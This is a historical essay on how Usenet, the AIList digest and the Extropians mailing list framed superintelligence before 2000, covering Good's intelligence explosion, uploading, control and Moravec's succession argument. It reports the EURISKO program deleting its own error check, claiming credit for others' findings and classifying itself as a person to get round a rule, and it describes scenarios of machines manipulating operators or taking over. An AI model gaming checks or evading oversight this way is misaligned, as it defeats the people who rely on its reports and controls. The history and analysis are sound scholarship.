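# How online communities before 2000 framed machine superintelligence and human obsolescence

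## The networks, their members and the ideas they began with

In the 1980s and 1990s, people argued online about what would happen to humanity once machines became more intelligent than humans. They wrote on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion boards that started in 1980, and on mailing lists, which email each message to every subscriber. Some welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Others hoped to copy their minds into computers, or to improve human brains before machines overtook them. A few worried about how to ensure that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would do what people wanted.

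The Extropians were a 1990s movement of technological optimists, many of them libertarian. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) credits their mailing list with many ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public.

### How the discussions travelled

Mailing lists came first. Research groups ran them on the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's computer network. By September 1982, Rich Zellich's directory, *List of lists* (1982), had more than fifty entries, on subjects from Rubik's Cube to arms control. To join a list, a newcomer usually wrote to a separate address, and a volunteer coordinator added their name. HUMAN-NETS, a list about a future worldwide computer network, had so many readers that its messages went out in one daily batch, called a digest, at off-peak hours.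 The moderator who compiled the digest could also decide what went in. On another list, the coordinator read every message before passing it on because "the authorities" had found some earlier ones in bad taste.

Few people could reach the ARPANET. In *Netnews*, his history of Usenet, Steven Bellovin (2023) explains that a site had to belong to the military or a defence contractor, or hold a Pentagon research contract. Bellovin designed Usenet in late 1979 with Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis of Duke University, while he was a graduate student at the University of North Carolina. Joining it required only a computer running Unix and a telephone line.

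A Usenet user wrote a post and filed it under one or more topics, called newsgroups. The user's computer exchanged new posts with a neighbouring computer by telephone, and the neighbour passed them to its own neighbours, until every participating machine that took the newsgroup held a copy. Each post carried a unique number, so that machines could discard duplicates, and a list of the machines it had already visited, so that other machines didn't send it back to them. Zellich's directory reached Usenet readers this way, and the route at the top of one surviving copy is "utzoo!decvax!duke!unc!smb". Read from right to left, it runs from Bellovin's account at North Carolina to Duke, then to a machine at the Digital Equipment Corporation, then to the zoology department of the University of Toronto.

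All this was slow, and long-distance calls were expensive. Duke offered to phone any site that reimbursed it for the calls. A site that Duke called once a day might wait a couple of days for an answer to a post. These delays probably favoured long, self-contained messages over quick replies. Bellovin expected at most a hundred sites and one or two posts a day. By 1987, according to the Stargate Internet Museum's *Usenet, 1979*, the network had grown from 10 computers to more than 5,000.

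Talk about the future got Usenet going. Mary Ann Horton, a doctoral student at Berkeley, built a gateway that fed it two busy ARPANET mailing lists, HUMAN-NETS and SF-LOVERS, the latter for science-fiction fans. Usenet therefore carried speculation about technology almost from the beginning, and its readers built computers for a living or were studying to do so.

Those readers were a narrow group. Posting required an account on a shared Unix machine, and at first most of these machines were in university computer science departments and corporate research laboratories. Employers could also read the posts. When Bellovin started work at Bell Labs, a manager three levels above him greeted him with a remark about his "flames", or angry posts. People with unusual views about the end of the human era had reason to hesitate before posting them under a work address.

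Commercial services brought more people into these discussions in the 1990s. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, a report forwarded by James Wilson (1994), names thirteen of the list's active members by email address. Nine used commercial providers such as Netcom, CompuServe and AOL, and four had university addresses. One address was British, and the rest look American. These people could afford a computer and a subscription and were comfortable arguing in English, which still excluded most of the people whose future they were discussing.

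### The venues, from AIList to the Extropians

AIList, a moderated email digest for AI researchers, began in 1983. The science-fiction newsgroups carried on from SF-LOVERS. By the end of the decade, cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about hackers, implants and artificial minds, had its own newsgroup, alt.cyberpunk.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, founded the newsgroup sci.nanotech and moderated it for a decade, according to his Lifeboat Foundation biography. The group discussed molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers, which the engineer Eric Drexler had set out in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The proposal was relevant to machine minds because someone who expected assemblers within a few decades could also expect enormously powerful computers, and instruments fine enough to map a brain cell by cell.

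The Extropians began with a print magazine, *Extropy*, whose title was a made-up opposite of entropy. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue in 1988. They then founded the Extropy Institute. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the founding to 1992, but the institute's closing statement, *Next Steps* (Extropy Institute, 2006), dates it to 1990. The mailing list dates from about 1991. Hal Finney (1996), a programmer and one of its best-known regulars, recalled joining in August 1991 and thought the list had started around then. Perry Metzger had set it up and soon handed it over.

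According to *The Subculture*, the group had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around the time the institute was founded. It overlapped with the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of activists for private encryption. Russell Whitaker's *PARTY* (1994), an invitation to a gathering before the first Extropian conference, in Sunnyvale in Silicon Valley, went to both groups' mailing lists. Bostrom, who knew the community well, judges that its best conversations were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals, but that the average post was much worse.

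*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed the principles that members shared: boundless expansion, self-transformation, "dynamic optimism", intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which meant free markets and a dislike of central control. More called the outlook transhumanist, meaning that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Artificial intelligence appears only briefly, between "swift electronic communications" and neuroscience in a long list of technologies that would speed up change. More asked for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but did not mention that machines might turn on people or push them aside. More expected humans and their machines to evolve together and finally become one.

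### Turing's expectation and Good's argument

In a 1951 talk, 45 years earlier, the mathematician Alan Turing had raised the possibility that More left out. He argued that once machine thinking began, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he offered no remedy.

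I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. The version that later writers quote most, Bostrom among them, dates from 1965 and runs like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
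4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often leave out.

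Step 3 is fairly secure. If human engineers managed to build the first such machine, a much better engineer ought to be able to improve on it. Step 4 is less secure, because it depends on how much ability each generation of machines gains. If each gains half as much as the one before, improvement never stops, but the total gain stays below twice the first gain and there is no explosion. If each gains at least as much as the one before, ability grows without limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition in step 1 does not establish which case is correct. The argument also gives no timescale, since a round of redesign might take a week or ten years.

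John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, had drawn a similar distinction in 1949, in lectures that Muehlhauser quotes. He described a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Below that level, each generation is simpler than the last, but above it the process can become "explosive". In 1998, members of the Extropians list were still arguing about whether AI would cross that level, and how fast.

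### Five ways of posing the issue

Turing and Good left open how people should feel about machines surpassing human intelligence, and what they should do about it. The online debates produced five main answers. Each is a framing, a way of defining the problem and what a person could do about it.

*Succession* is the view that machines will replace humanity as its heirs, and that this is acceptable or good. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors, but he opposed this and called for the destruction of every machine. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who supported succession, granted in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threaten human existence. Moravec argued, however, that a culture has little choice but to build them, because if it stands still it will sooner or later meet a virus, an asteroid or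 a dying sun that it cannot survive.

*Uploading* means copying or moving a human mind into a computer. Bostrom divides it into three steps: scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running a model of that network on a powerful computer. The person would then live on as software, in a robot body or a simulated world. The problem in this case is how humans can join the machines. The main philosophical doubt, on which transhumanists themselves disagree, is whether the copy would be the same person or a stranger with the same memories.

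*Enhancement* meant making human minds more capable so that they would not be left behind. Its technical name was intelligence amplification, or IA, as opposed to building a separate artificial mind. This framing was the closest to the official Extropian creed and the only one that members could act on immediately. More's recommended methods included neurochemical enhancers, computer networks, fuzzy logic and meditation, with direct links between brain and computer to follow "soon".

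*Unpredictable runaway* is the idea that people cannot know what would follow Good's intelligence explosion. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that a merely intelligent person could hardly hope to predict the effects of an ultraintelligent machine. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made the same idea famous in 1993 as the "singularity". If it is right, detailed plans for the period after the explosion are worth little, and any influence people have must come before it.

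*Control* is the problem of making sure that a superintelligence does what people want. Good raised it in 1959, writing that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 Good had also explained why an off switch would not be enough and why the machine's motivation mattered more. The machine could recommend older men as its operators, since they would not worry about losing their jobs, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

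People combined these framings freely. Good's 1965 argument includes both runaway and control, and More's *Principles* endorse enhancement and uploading while noting that only "some of us" expected a singularity. The framings still have different practical implications, because a person who expects to merge with the machines has much less reason to work on controlling them.

### What survives of the record

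The Usenet record of the 1980s is incomplete but large, largely because the zoology department in Toronto kept tapes of what passed through its computer. The public record of the Extropians list has a deliberate gap at the beginning, because the list was private for its first five years. Harvey Newstrom, whom Yudkowsky (1999) quotes in a post to the list, remembered it as open only to paying members, who were banned from copying messages to outsiders. One consideration, More later confirmed, was to let people speak without their words getting back to an employer. *Re: PR disasters* (2000) attributes the rule mostly to public relations, since people who expected their words to be used against them later would censor themselves.

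The public archive opened on 25 July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. Within two weeks members were discussing how to rescue the earlier material. Tim Freeman (1996) pointed out that whoever published it would have to get permission from a great many people or take the blame for not asking. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, proposed that everyone send their private copies to one volunteer, who would run a program to delete the words of anyone who had not agreed. The proposal did not lead to a public archive of those years. In 1999 Yudkowsky learned that the first five years were missing and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) answered that the messages still existed and that "practically all" of them were in More's own possession.

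Later accounts disagree about the dates. Muehlhauser wrote that the private period ended in 1998, but readers corrected him because the public files include messages from 1996 and 1997. The end date of the first archive is also uncertain. Giulio Prisco, a long-time member, writes in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that it runs to 2003, and that the official archive of the successor list, now called ExI-Chat, starts in October of that year. Other accounts describe a gap of about a year and a half between the two. An interactive archive that went online in 2026 combines them and holds about 256,000 messages. Roughly 130,000 of these, by some 2,000 authors, come from the older list. The collection does not supply the missing messages from before July 1996.

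This limits what anyone can infer. If an argument first appears in the archive in late 1996, its author may have been repeating something members had debated in 1992. Even if nobody in the public record before 1996 seems worried about controlling machines, members may have raised the worry in private. Nobody can count how many people held each framing in those years, and even after 1996 a count of posts reflects the people who wrote most and leaves out the silent subscribers. Individual dates can also be unreliable. The index for one month in 2000 runs from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong.

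The surviving record from before 1996 is lopsided. All 17 issues of *Extropy* survive as scans, a few list messages survive because somebody forwarded them elsewhere, and several well-known essays because their authors put them on the web. Most of the replies, in which other members may have criticized those essays, remain unpublished.

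## The AI researchers' email digest, 1983 to 1987

AIList left a public record of both sides of its arguments, unlike the early Extropians list. The *Artificial Intelligence List (AIList) Digest* archive holds about 8,000 items from April 1983 to December 1987, or roughly 140 a month. Many contributors were trying to build intelligent machines for a living. In issues 87 to 105, from 1 to 29 November 1983, they argued at length about whether a machine could think, have a soul or deserve rights, but said very little about what would happen if machines became more capable than people.

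### Ken Laws's rules and readers

Kenneth Laws ran the list from SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. In *AIList Digest V1 #1*, Laws (1983) welcomed "anything from tutorials to rampant speculation", including half-baked ideas, jokes and poems. The main limit was on topics that other mailing lists covered. "Robotic mythology", for instance, might belong on SF-LOVERS, the science-fiction list. He also reserved the right to reject anything obscene, libelous, irrelevant or pointless. A post about machines taking over could have counted as speculation or as mythology, so these rules alone don't explain why such posts were rare.

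The list began with about 168 direct subscribers, roughly half of them at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Others read it on shared bulletin boards, and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had 94 readers of its own. Two weeks later Laws linked the digest in both directions to the Usenet newsgroup net.ai, which brought in programmers from telephone companies and smaller universities. The field was growing. Dave Touretzky, an organiser of that year's main American AI conference, reported in the AIList Digest (1983) of 2 September that about 2,000 people attended and another 1,700 came just for the tutorials. Part of the attraction was expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

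### Loops, boredom and "electronic slaves"

One long thread began when Stan Shebs of the University of Utah asked how a program that learns, or rewrites itself, can avoid getting stuck in an endless loop. Members called this the halting problem, after Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. In the AIList Digest (1983) of 1 November, Bob Warfield of Rice University pointed out that a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle look for loops among them. There are far too many states for this to help much. Calton Pu thought loops were only part of the trouble, since a program that needs a thousand years to finish is no more useful than one that never does. Pu proposed a program that would compare its progress with the resources it had spent. Aaron Werman objected that no general method can tell whether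 a program is getting closer to a solution, so any such monitor would really be only a time limit.

Ed Nather, at the University of Texas, noticed that people escape from loops because they get bored. He wrote in the AIList Digest of 5 November that programs could do the same, but then "we will lose our electronic slaves", which do tedious jobs without complaint. Mark Terribile thought engineers could build one machine that got bored, "in a controlled way", to work on Fermat's last theorem, and another that didn't, to inspect camshafts.

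The exchange was light-hearted, but it touched on control, because a trait that helps a machine solve hard problems might also make it less willing to do its owner's work. Terribile's answer works only if designers can decide which machines have the trait and how strongly. Neither participant asked what would happen if designers couldn't.

### Minsky and Batali on defining intelligence

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, thought much of the discussion was a waste of time. In the AIList Digest of 4 November, he argued that biologists study how viruses work without first settling whether viruses are alive. He considered "intelligence" a social word that people applied to abilities they admired in others and didn't understand. He therefore thought researchers should study particular mechanisms under their own names, such as heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb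 to decide which possibilities to try first.

John Batali, also at MIT, replied that AI researchers were trying to build something as well as study it. He argued that anyone who claimed to be building artificial life or intelligence would need some way to judge the result. He also asked why heuristic search was interesting, if not because it seemed the right thing for an intelligent program to do, and added that a good definition of intelligence might help someone write such a program. Minsky concluded that they were talking past each other and left, complaining that he had seen "absolutely no shred of good ideas in this forum".

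A few days later, Richard O'Keefe wrote from Edinburgh that if physicists define light as whatever a light meter measures, the definition doesn't tell anyone how to make light. This counts against Batali's last claim but not his main point, because a builder still needs a meter to know whether the lamp works. Another MIT contributor added that people who were paying millions for AI research would find it odd if its leaders couldn't say what they were investigating.

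I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids much of this difficulty because it compares machines with people one activity at a time, but nobody in the exchange mentioned it. They were still discussing what would make a machine intelligent at all, and the consequences of greater-than-human intelligence didn't come up.

### Souls, rights and robots that enjoy their work

A newcomer who posted as "achut" treated "soul", "consciousness" and "self-awareness" as synonyms and held that all three arise from intelligence. If so, lacking a soul can't prevent a machine from being intelligent. In the same issue of the AIList Digest, Paul Dubuc asked whether it would be murder to destroy a machine that had human consciousness, or to let it wear out when its owner could go on repairing it indefinitely. Laws expected the courts to decide. Two days later, Rodney Hoffman of Xerox returned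 to an earlier discussion of awareness and sent in a passage from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Rorty called personhood "a matter of decision rather than knowledge" and held that people credit feelings to beings they can imagine talking to.

A contributor at the University of Oklahoma warned that when one group denies souls to another, slavery usually follows. Robert Frederking of Carnegie Mellon disputed the history in the AIList Digest of 9 November, arguing that slave owners had often granted that their slaves had souls and found other excuses. He then defended owning robots that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough that a questioner takes it for a person. He argued that "we can probably make a robot really enjoy being a slave" by giving it suitable top-level goals. He would have banned the same treatment of human fetuses, and probably of fetuses that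 scientists had built from scratch. This distinction is hard to defend, because if enjoyment makes servitude acceptable for a robot, it should also do so for an engineered human, and Frederking gave no reason why biology should matter.

Frederking also assumed that designers could give a machine the goals they intended. Good, too, had held in 1959 that a machine's aims were what mattered, but he thought people still had to get them right.

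A week later Laws described a program that had gone wrong in just this way. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, had told a Stanford audience about three bugs in EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules:

- It had never recorded an error of a certain kind, so it deleted the code that checked for such errors. The first one occurred soon afterwards.
- One of its rules seemed to have discovered a great many other useful rules. In fact it worked by attaching its own name to whatever the system found.
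- It needed to ask a question at four in the morning, when its rules allowed questions only if a person was present. It classified itself as a person and asked.

AI safety researchers now call the second kind of failure reward hacking, meaning that a program scores well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to assess. Contributors to AIList treated it as a programming anecdote. In the digest of 20 November, Aaron Temin suggested repairs, such as running the error check only before the program announced a discovery, and joked that the credit-stealing rule resembled some professors. Nobody asked what a more capable program might do with the same freedom to edit its own code.

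### What they said about machines surpassing people

The remarks about superhuman machines in these nineteen issues would fit on a page. Marion Hakanson of Oregon State University wrote that a very fast intelligent machine would not make people unintelligent: "it just makes it more intelligent than we are". Jim Lewis, writing about medical diagnosis, saw no reason to think that human experts would always be better than machines. Dave Curry, a student at Purdue, asked what program people would want if computers could be "infinitely" intelligent. Curry jokingly wished for a compiler "that does what I meant, not what I said".

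The AIList Digest of 28 November also announced a talk by Batali about a program that would understand how it worked and use that understanding to improve itself. Good's intelligence explosion depends on a similar step. Batali was concerned that such a program might never get anything done, because it could think forever about how to think.

The novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that make robots protect and obey people, don't appear in these issues, although they were familiar at the time. *The Legal Rights of Robots*, an article from the mid-1980s, considered how people might abuse a robot that had to obey them under the second law. Members of the Extropians list discussed the laws in 1998 in the thread *Re: The AI revolution*.

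The most serious warning came from David Rogers, who had been doing doctoral work on parallel computing. In the AIList Digest of 14 November, Rogers predicted that the military uses of AI would dwarf the atomic bomb and that its civilian effects might be as large. Rogers argued that researchers therefore had to learn what their work would do to people, choose projects accordingly instead of following the grants, and tell the public. Building massive centres of power, Rogers wrote, "increases the risk of humans dominated by machine". The surrounding questions are about who would hold power and have access to information, so the warning concerned machines as instruments of powerful people rather than machines that escape control.

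Charlie Crummer of the Aerospace Corporation replied that refusing immoral work would change little, because someone else would do it. He said researchers also had to influence how the government used their ideas. Two days later, the digest carried the Defense Department's announcement of a programme to build autonomous vehicles, a "mechanized co-pilot" and systems for managing battles, at an estimated cost of $600 million over five years. Researchers were still debating military funding in 1987, when David Smith, who was working on the co-pilot project, argued in reply to the AIList Digest (1987) that military projects were excellent for finding out which AI techniques really worked.

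### Jobs

Unemployment was a more familiar worry. In the third issue, Laws included a May 1983 Usenet post by Templeton, at the University of Waterloo, that dismissed the idea that AI would put good programmers out of work. Templeton argued that programmers spend more time designing than coding, so a machine would have to pass the Turing test before it could replace them. Templeton thought a program that took over the tedious parts would only make them rich, and doubted that computers would be designing things like compilers within ten years.

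Marcel Schoppers of the University of Illinois was less cheerful, writing in the AIList Digest of 21 November that new technology might create as many jobs as it destroyed, but not everyone could keep up. Schoppers added that the Industrial Revolution had ruined many people who never saw its benefits, and liked the suggestion of building expert systems in economics to plan for the effects of AI. A contributor named Dietz, at the University of Southern California, replied that nobody could test such systems because economists couldn't predict these effects. Dietz granted that some workers would lose but didn't see why this should bother a computer scientist, who would get cheaper goods and face no risk of a layoff, an argument that assumes machines would never learn to do computer science.

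### Nilsson's fifty years

Nils Nilsson, a senior scientist at SRI, was not confident that any kind of work was safe. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, published in *AI Magazine*, Nilsson (1984) argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labour and that people should welcome this, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their jobs. He also reported that many AI scientists believed AI "inevitably will equal and surpass human mental abilities", if not within twenty years then surely within fifty, by 2034.

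Robert Park of Fairborn, Ohio, read the sentence to several friends who had nothing to do with computers. Park reported in *Letters to the Editor* (Kornell, Park and colleagues, 1985) that a typical answer was "They've been watching too much television." Park thought that a machine would probably never learn a language just by listening and watching, as every small child does, and doubted that machines could do original AI research. The second doubt is more important because if machines can't do AI research, they can't design better machines, and Good's intelligence explosion never starts.

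Nilsson replied that Park hadn't said whether the obstacle was technical difficulty or something special about living things, and that he wouldn't bet on either. Neither man gave much of an argument. The friends' reaction is evidence only of public opinion, and Nilsson gave no reason to expect success within fifty years.

The other critics wrote mainly about economics. Joop Schopman, in the Netherlands, rejected the idea that AI would compete with people in everything but still expected enormous unemployment from more efficient industry. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania called the article the kind of fantasy researchers produce when they want funding, and asked how often factory workers had voted on automation. Nilsson answered that the vote would be fair only if workers could choose to automate and keep an income without the job. Nobody in the *Letters to the Editor* asked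 whether machines that surpassed people would go on working for them. The writers treated human obsolescence as a problem of income and leisure. Decades later, when others were warning of threats to human existence, Nilsson still gave employment as his own concern in *The Future of Work*.

### Why AIList said so little about it

At least some people on AIList must have known Nilsson's views. He worked at the same institute as Laws and, according to Schopman, had raised the subject at an international conference in August 1983. Yet the closest match to his forecast in the November issues is Turing's prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. The prediction appeared in a newspaper review of a Turing biography, which the AIList Digest reprinted on 15 November, and nobody discussed it in the next seven issues. After Nilsson's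 article appeared, the AIList Digest (1984) of 3 September listed such topics as speech recognition, user modelling and a joke about the Turing test, but one issue isn't enough to show that members ignored the article all summer.

The contributors' messages suggest that they were cautious because they were afraid of promising too much. Ralph Johnson, a doctoral student at Cornell, complained in November 1983 that AI had kept none of its past promises and asked whether it would change the world more than ordinary computing. Tom Dietterich defended the field in several messages, but he answered that question with "I don't know" and preferred to call the great promises goals. Mike Walker warned that military and industrial managers would be disillusioned within a few years, which could cost researchers their funding. Richard Treitel had already given readers a precedent in the AIList Digest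 of 9 September, writing that a critical government report had made AI "virtually a dirty word in Britain for ten years". By the following summer there was even more to lose, because *Business Week* had put AI on its cover and about 40 companies were trying to sell expert systems (Laws, 1984).

This explains their caution about products better than their silence about a date fifty years away, since no customer could hold a prediction that distant against them. Tom Portegys of Bell Labs offered a simpler reason in the AIList Digest of 15 November. He argued that people didn't need to worry much about whether a machine was intelligent until one arrived, and that by then they would know how to behave towards it. That is reasonable if machines improve slowly, but if Good was right that the first ultraintelligent machine would soon design a better one, people who waited for it to arrive might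 have very little time to decide anything.

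## Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" on Usenet, 1992: machines as successors

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist, was not afraid of promising too much, unlike most contributors to AIList. In 1992 he wrote "Pigs in Cyberspace", a talk for the American Library Association in which intelligent machines fill the universe and humans can keep up only by ceasing to be human. On 4 October Jason Asbahr, at the University of Houston, posted the full text to the newsgroup alt.cyberpunk as *Hans Moravec's Speech* (Asbahr, 1992).

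### Where the argument came from

Moravec had been making the case for succession since he was a student at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), he reasoned that thinking machines would cost less to build and maintain than people, and could live in open space without air or pressure. Communities with more machines and fewer people would therefore outgrow the others without attacking them. If one community doubles every year and another every ten years, after twenty years the first has grown about a millionfold and the second fourfold. Moravec wrote that humans would become a "parasitic drag", and that a descendant "of our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe.

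In that essay, Moravec offered uploading, which he later called downloading, as a way out "for the egomaniacs among us". A surgeon, probably a machine, would replace a conscious patient's brain with computer simulations, one small clump of cells at a time. The patient could press a button to switch each simulation on and off, and should notice no difference. Moravec retold the operation in his book *Mind Children* and in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from the book. But uploaded people would keep exchanging their own skills and memories for better ones, and before long little of the original person would be left.

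*After Life* also explains why Moravec expected all this within decades. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. A tenfold error would move these dates by less than seven years, so the roughness of the estimate hardly matters. Software is a bigger problem, because matching the brain also requires knowing what to run on a fast enough computer.

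John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, refereed *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986), he recommended publication but thought Moravec should admit to more wishful thinking. None of his nine numbered criticisms addressed whether it would be good for machines to replace people.

### The argument of the talk

The 1992 talk joined uploading to succession in six steps:

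1. Machines are better suited to space than people are, so as they become more intelligent they will settle it.
2. When little empty territory remains, success will depend on making better use of the matter one already has. Moravec expected this competition to shrink and refine machinery until all activity was computation and the inhabited universe had become a "cyberspace".
3. People can follow the machines there. They will begin by controlling distant robots or simulated bodies through a harness, go on to connect their nerves directly, and finally replace failing brain tissue with electronics until nothing biological is left.
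4. A human mind still needs the illusion of a body. Moravec pointed out that people in sensory-deprivation tanks start to hallucinate after twelve hours. An uploaded person must therefore pay to run a simulated body and surroundings, while a chess program, which knows only positions and moves, needs neither.
5. Everyone in cyberspace buys memory and computing time by selling their work. Those who earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others. An uploaded human would be like a deep-sea diver in a heavy suit "among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins".
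6. To save money, uploaded people will get rid of the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and eventually their innermost thought processes, which they will replace with programs bought from AIs. Moravec wrote that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

If Moravec was right, uploading only delays human replacement, though people usually thought of it as an alternative. In his account, nobody has to force the replacement, because the uploaded person chooses the more efficient option at each step. The argument also complicates Max More's hope that humans and their machines would merge, since in Moravec's version the machines contribute nearly everything that survives.

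### Counting the cities

Moravec also estimated how many people this cyberspace could hold. He mentioned a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein suggesting that the mass and volume of a hydrogen atom could store about a megabyte, but cautiously assumed that storing one bit would take 100 atoms. In the table, 10^56 means a 1 followed by 56 zeros.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | 10^56 |
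| Bits they could store, at 100 atoms per bit | 10^54 |
| Bits for one human brain | 10^15 |
| Bits for a person with body and surroundings (1,000 times more) | 10^18 |
| Bits for a city of a million people | 10^24 |
| Cities per solar system (10^54 ÷ 10^24) | 10^30 |
| Cities per galaxy of 10^11 stars | 10^41 |
| Cities in a visible universe of 10^11 galaxies | 10^52 |

The post gives the last figure as 10^51, but it should be 10^52. That is the product of 10^41 and 10^11, and also of 10^30 cities and the 10^22 stars that Moravec counted in the visible universe. The copy on his own website, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), contains the same error, so Asbahr didn't introduce it. The argument is rough enough that a factor of ten doesn't affect it.

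Even with this much room, minds would have to economize, because 10^30 is only about a hundred doublings. If one city's population doubled every year, and every additional million people needed a new city, the solar system would be full in a century. Minds that can copy themselves can use up almost any amount of space, so the competition Moravec describes never ends.

The table also gives the size of the human handicap, since a person with a simulated body and surroundings needs 1,000 times as much memory as the brain alone. Moravec didn't explain where this figure came from, and it may be much too high, because a million neighbours could share one simulated city instead of each needing a private one. If so, people would be under less pressure to give up the simulation.

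### Whether competition settles the matter

Step 5 assumes that uploaded people have only their work to sell. Someone who owned even a tiny part of the solar system could live on the rent and keep a simulated body for as long as they liked. Moravec described something similar in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). People on Earth would vote themselves pensions from taxes on automated industries, and laws built into robot companies' software would make the companies want to obey. Anyone who wanted to go far beyond human limits would have to give up their legal rights and leave the planet, with enough money to set up a home in space. In this essay, voters, not efficiency, determine how people on Earth live, at least for a while. Robin Hanson examined the economics of uploads more closely a year later.

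Moravec didn't expect the arrangement to protect people forever. Former humans and abandoned company divisions, which he called "Exes", would live in space beyond the reach of these laws. They would develop faster than anything on Earth, and their neighbours would probably eat any that fell behind. This is a serious argument because rules against unlimited growth have to hold everywhere; a single group that escapes them can outgrow all the others.

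Even so, Moravec's argument is about what will happen, and it doesn't support his further view that people should be glad of it. A weed may outcompete the other plants in a garden without giving the gardener any reason to be pleased. Moravec's older argument, that a culture which stands still will eventually meet a disaster it can't survive, is a better reason to want capable descendants, but it doesn't show that they have to replace the people who made them.

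Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer, questioned Moravec about this for *Wired* magazine in *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995). Moravec replied that nobody could stop progress, and that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". When Platt asked about people who didn't welcome this progress, Moravec answered that they would get used to it. He also said that people would have a choice about whether to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that could learn, then one that claimed to be conscious.

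But customers who buy a cleaning robot haven't agreed to what its successors do fifty years later. In the same interview, Moravec predicted that the dangerous machines would come from research stations in space whose parent companies had gone bankrupt. The machines would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and would eventually want the Earth for themselves. He thought the takeover would be "swift and painless".

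### Whether the heirs would share human values

Moravec told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and that they would no more cause human extinction than children cause the extinction of their parents' generation. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because they expect the children to care about many of the same things. But in the 1992 talk, Moravec expected the concerns of the future minds to be as far from human concerns as human affairs are from those of bacteria, and this didn't trouble him.

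*The Age of Robots*, a year later, was more reassuring. In it he argued that long-lived minds that remember everyone they deal with have good reason to be honest, because nobody would trade with a known cheat. Each mind would also keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed. But constitutions would evolve too, and Darwinian selection would be "the final arbiter". If so, decency would last only where it helped a mind survive. A machine's reputation among other machines might not depend on how it treated humans, who would have little to trade and no way to retaliate.

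Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, had already drawn a darker conclusion from the same mechanism. In a May 1989 essay, he described "artilects", or artificial intellects, that would improve themselves by trying out changes to their own structure. A machine can judge most changes by its goals, but it has no higher standard for judging changes to the goals themselves, so survival might be the only test left. After enough of these experiments, a machine could lose its sympathy for people and, if materials ran short, get rid of them as readily as people kill mosquitoes. De Garis thought Asimov's laws of robotics would offer no protection, because a machine that altered itself at random could alter them too.

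De Garis was ambivalent about building such machines, and asked whether preventing the next stage of evolution might be a crime on a cosmic scale. In the essay, he predicted a bitter and possibly military conflict between "Cosmists", who would want to set the artilects free, and "Terras", who would want humans to remain dominant. De Garis and Moravec agreed that people could not control the values of machines that evolved in this way, but disagreed about how much this mattered.

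The mathematician Roger Penrose raised a different doubt in *Matter Over Mind* (Penrose, 1990), a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He argued that if a computer could do everything a brain does without being conscious, as the philosopher John Searle held, then people who handed over their authority and their bodies would leave the planet to "insentient robots". Penrose thought that computers would never achieve real understanding, and he complained that Moravec hadn't mentioned that the question was controversial. He also distrusted the push-button test, because as the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient would remain to notice anything missing.

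In his talk, Moravec did not establish whether machines can be conscious. He wrote that a chess program's consciousness "is pure chess", which assumes that the program is conscious. An advocate of succession has to settle this question, because if the machines that replace humans feel nothing, no one will be left to enjoy the future.

### The promised replay

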